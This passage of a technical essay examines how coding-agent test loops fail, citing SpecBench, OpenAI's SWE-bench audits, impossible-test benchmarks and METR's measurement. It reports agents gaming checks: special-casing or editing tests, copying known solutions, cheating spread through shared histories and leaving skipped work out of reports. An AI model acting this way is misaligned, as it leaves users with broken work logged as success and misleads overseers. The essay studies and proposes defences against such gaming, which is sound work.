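| 10 | 73 | 14 | 13 | 66% |
| 20 | 74 | 19 | 7 | 99% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds about one correct result and five wrong ones. The pass rate rises from 87 to 93 percent, so a dashboard that shows only the pass rate would show an improvement.

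The best limit on attempts depends on what a wrong result costs. At the earlier prices of $2 per attempt and $20 for a finished task, the best limit with a perfect check was five. With a check that makes mistakes, the limit stays at five if accepting a wrong result costs $20, but falls to two if it costs $80. A better check is worth more than extra attempts. Cutting false acceptances from 5 to 1 percent, with a limit of 20, would give 79 correct results and only 5 wrong ones.

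A harness can also accept early passes and send late ones to a person for review. In this example, about 15 results pass on attempts 6 to 20, and 6 of them are correct. Review would recover those 6 without accepting the other 9.

False rejections matter most when the agent is allowed few attempts. Iyengar describes a coding agent that solved 32.5 percent of real software issues with one attempt each. Filtering the patches through a model judge lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the agent could not try again after the judge rejected a correct patch. But the comparison counts an empty result as no better than a wrong one, and a developer who would have to find and undo a bad patch may still prefer the filter.

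For repairs, the limit depends on *α* and *β*, which a developer can estimate by comparing labelled results before and after a repair. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 such pairs. If first results are already correct more often than *α*/(*α* + *β*), the agent should leave accepted results alone and repair only those that the check gives strong reason to doubt. The developer should measure the rates separately for each round, because the first round can look much better than the fifth. For fresh attempts, Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform identically at a small budget and very differently at a large one. A trial with three attempts therefore can't justify a limit of thirty.

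After a rejection, the harness can also choose between repairing the answer and starting over. A repair gives a correct result with probability *b*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *b*)*α*, and a fresh attempt with probability *p*. If *b* is 0.2, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, repair succeeds 42 percent of the time, so it is the better choice unless *p* is higher than that. Damage doesn't accumulate across fresh attempts, as it can with repairs. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, repairs raised the share of correct answers from 45 to 87 percent in two rounds. The researchers then began corrupting the repairer's copy of the problem, and by round six the share had fallen to 12 percent. Independent attempts with the same budget stayed between 47 and 85 percent throughout.

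## When the check passes but the task is not done

Some of a check's mistakes recur on every attempt, and an agent that sees the check's results can adapt to those mistakes. An external check can omit part of the task or reject correct work, and an agent can satisfy it without doing what the user asked. The CSV importer illustrates all three faults.

| Fault | Example | Error | Effect on a loop that runs until the check passes |
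|---|---|---|---|
| The check omits part of the task | The tests cover quoted text and empty fields, but never in the same file | False acceptance | The loop ends too early and records a success |
| The check rejects correct work | A test expects 03/04/2026 to be 4 March, but the user's files put the day first | False rejection | The loop runs to its limit, or the agent breaks correct code to pass |
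| The agent satisfies only the check | The importer handles the test file and no other | False acceptance | The loop ends, and extra attempts give the agent more chances to do this |

If a test rejects every correct importer, the agent cannot pass it honestly, so the loop can end only by reaching a limit or accepting a wrong result.

### Tests that omit part of the task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can overstate what a program does. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which cover one feature each. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the features. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test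 does both in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source coding agent OpenCode with several other models. Most runs passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, whichever of three strategies the outer loop used. The gap varied much more between individual programs.

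| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, early version | 53% | 43% |
| C compiler by Codex, version the loop selected | 97% | 0% |
| SQL database by one agent | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human guidance | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The two Codex versions came from the same run. The early version was a real compiler, but the loop kept the other one because it passed more of the visible tests, though it could compile nothing else. A harness that keeps the best version, as the importer loop does, can make the same mistake if its check is the only measure of "best".

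Larger tasks had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent improved its score without meeting the user's goal, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, agents built each feature separately, and the features failed when used together. Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of ability, since combining features is harder. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, rose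 by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests therefore help when the agent could do the work but had no signal that the work was missing.

The human-guided compiler had a different problem. Its developer had tested it on more than 900 C programs from an established test suite, and it passed them all, but the suite contained only valid programs. Almost all its failures on *SpecBench* involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, so testing it on more valid ones wouldn't have revealed those failures.

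A measured threshold can also miss part of the task. In an earlier study in the same paper by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. In 73.8 percent of cases, the piece ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The gap between the success rates for the code alone and for full training grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds to 57.8 after a hundred. Some of these pieces may have accounted for little of the total training time. The equivalent precaution for the importer is to time it on a few of the user's real files as well as the fixed one.

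### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found that many of their tests reject correct solutions. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The audits used different samples, so their headline percentages aren't comparable.

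| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that OpenAI reviewed closely | 138 that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task, and separately AI agents with a researcher's final judgement |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents |
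| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 34% or 27%, which OpenAI rounds to about 30% |

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a capable model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16 percent. The SWE-bench Pro figure covers all 731 tasks, but it depends on the filter having missed nothing important.

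In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required something the description left out. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs in a mathematical function, only one of which is in the description.

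These tests all pass on the maintainers' own fix, so running a check on one known solution doesn't show that it accepts other correct ones. To detect this fault, a developer needs a second correct solution, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the first.

Some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro reject correct work, but OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. The SWE-bench Verified audit was unlikely to find such tests because it started from problems that the model had failed. A developer who reviews only an agent's failures is unlikely to find them for the same reason.

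The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are faulty, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but models may also know the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions, and that in one case the model's reasoning included a required name it recalled from the project's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions.

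The audits probably overstate how often tests reject correct work in an ordinary agent loop. The benchmarks hide their tests, whereas a coding agent can usually read the error message and add the missing function name. The open-source developers had also written the tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions. But the error message doesn't help when the test requires wrong behaviour, as with the importer's date. The agent then has to fail the test, change it or write wrong code.

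### How often agents satisfy only the check

Researchers can measure how agents respond to such a test by making it impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from existing benchmarks and either changed the expected result of one test or added a test that contradicts another. No program that follows the task description can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave the short problems from *ImpossibleBench* to three newer Claude models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar problems with one faulty test.

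| Model | Tasks | Share passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Real software issues, one changed test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Real software issues, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Short problems, one changed test | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Short problems, one changed test | 43% (39 of 90) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Short problems, one changed test | 6% (5 of 90) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Short problems, one changed test | 3% (2 of 60) |
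| GPT-5.6 Luna | Programming problems, one faulty test | 7% |

None of the three Claude 5.5 models passed a short problem with contradictory tests, so Sonnet's rate over both kinds is 21.7 percent. The three studies used different instructions and tools, so small differences between their results are meaningless. The figures for real software come from 2025, and GPT-5's low rate on short problems shows that the newer results can't replace them.

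These rates show how often agents cheat when they can't pass honestly, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. They apply to a loop whose check contains a faulty test, and the audits suggest that such tests aren't rare.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the prompt. With contradictory tests on short problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of runs under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one. For o3, the strict prompt lowered the rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. An agent that passed was following one of two conflicting instructions, so "cheating" may be too harsh a word.

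When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. A goal such as "continue until all tests pass" implies much the same thing and may also encourage cheating, so it should include instructions for what to do if a test contradicts the task.

Repeated attempts make cheating slightly more common. Across all the models that Zhong and colleagues tested on real software, allowing several submissions with feedback raised honest passes on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent and cheating on the contradictory versions from 33 to 38 percent. In the 55 cases of cheating that Ghosh timed, the median was at the fourth step, and 16 agents cheated before running any test. The number of failed test runs in a row didn't distinguish agents that cheated from those that didn't. A lower limit on attempts would therefore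 prevent only some of the cheating, and instructions need to be in place before the agent starts.

When several agents share a history of submissions, rejecting one that cheated may not stop later agents from cheating too. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 submissions that had cheated, but the submissions stayed in the record that the next agents read. Of 172 agents that saw them, 59 cheated. A harness can avoid this by leaving rejected work out of the next agent's context and passing on only a description of the fault. Models also differ here. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

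### What cheating did to one measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that how evaluators treat cheating can determine the result of an evaluation. In June it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed.

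| How METR treated detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A harness that records only whether the check passed would produce the largest figure, which is about 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

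METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as failures could make the estimate too high, because METR may have missed some cheating, or too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness, but METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect this rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

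A developer who compares agents by pass rate has the same problem on a smaller scale. By recording detected cheating as its own terminal state, separate from success and ordinary failure, the developer can at least see how much it affects the comparison.

### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy helps with some of the faults and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Main cost |
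|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Omissions and results fitted to the visible tests | Faulty held-out tests | Someone has to write them, and the agent gets no feedback from them |
| Protected test files | Changes to the tests | Every other way to satisfy only the check | The agent can't repair a faulty test |
| Checks of several kinds | Omissions | Requirements that nobody thought of | More chances to reject correct work |
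| A review of the changes | Results fitted to the check | Faults with a plausible explanation | A model call or a person's time |
| A way to report an impossible task | Faulty tests, and the cheating they provoke | Omissions | The agent may give up too early |

**Held-out tests.** When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. *SpecBench* suggests a compromise in which the agent sees tests of single features, and the harness holds back tests of feature combinations until the end. *SpecBench* averages 93 held-out tests per task and 59 visible ones, so the extra work is considerable.

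A held-out test works only while the agent can't see its results, because an agent that receives each failure can fit its code to that test too. If the agent needs another attempt, the harness could return the relevant part of the specification instead, and keep a further set of tests for the final decision. Held-out tests also make wrong rejections harder to notice, because the agent can't point out that a test requires a name it was never given. A person should therefore read a failure before treating it as the agent's mistake.

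**Protected test files.** Making the tests read-only was especially effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, and less effective for models that cheated in other ways. In all 55 cases that Ghosh examined, the test files were unchanged at the end, so comparing them with the originals would have caught nothing. Protection is still worth having because it has little downside, and agents solved about as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

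**Checks of several kinds.** The human-guided compiler needed tests with invalid input rather than more with valid input. The importer could likewise have one test with malformed files it should refuse and another that compares its output with the old importer's on real files. As with a long rubric, each added check can cause more false rejections, so it makes more sense to add checks for known gaps than to add them without a specific gap in mind.

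A model that reviews the agent's changes can catch problems that fixed rules miss. In Ghosh's study, a reviewing model caught all 55 cases of cheating, while fixed rules caught 27. The reviewer also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, some because the original task had a faulty test. In a later trial, however, only a fixed rule detected an attempt to use the network.

Those were short problems. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that reviewing models caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on real software with many files. The reviewers sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the odd behaviour kept the program compatible with older versions. Newer models may do better, but *Truthgate* didn't test them on large changes. For a large change, a person should at least read the parts that affect the tests or treat particular inputs differently.

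Having the agent review its own progress is less reliable. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues prompted agents to look for reward hacking whenever their score improved. This lowered the rate of hacking from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on graphics code, but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a set of optimisation problems. Asking directly for a final report worked better in Ghosh's study. All 55 reports disclosed the cheating, while Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 cases before being asked. But agents in other studies often left skipped work out of their reports, so a clean report doesn't prove that the work is sound.

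The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the instructions. Ghosh added one of four sentences to Claude Sonnet 5.5's prompt and reran the same 60 impossible tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks passed by cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 |

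The model still solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each added sentence, compared with 29 without one. A sample of 30 tasks can rule out only a large loss, and Ghosh tested the last three sentences only on this model.

An agent that is forbidden to cheat needs another option when a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking a person for help. On real software with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The agents solved slightly fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on work they could have finished.

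The harness also has to act on an agent's report that a task is impossible. *Knowing When to Stop* (Yoko Li, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude Code's goal command was set to raise a web page's speed score to 100, although a server delay capped the score at about 89. The agent correctly declared the goal impossible at around the fifth attempt, but the evaluating model sent it back to work 14 times. The first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89, and the other $2.84 gained nothing. This is a single trial by an investor, but it shows that letting an agent report an impossible task doesn't help if another model can keep rejecting the report.

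The importer loop could handle such a report without a model's approval. The agent would name the failing test and quote the requirement it contradicts, and the harness would save the current version and end the run as blocked. If the test has the date format wrong, the user can correct it in a minute and restart. If the test is right, the user has lost some time, but no faulty importer has been logged as a success.
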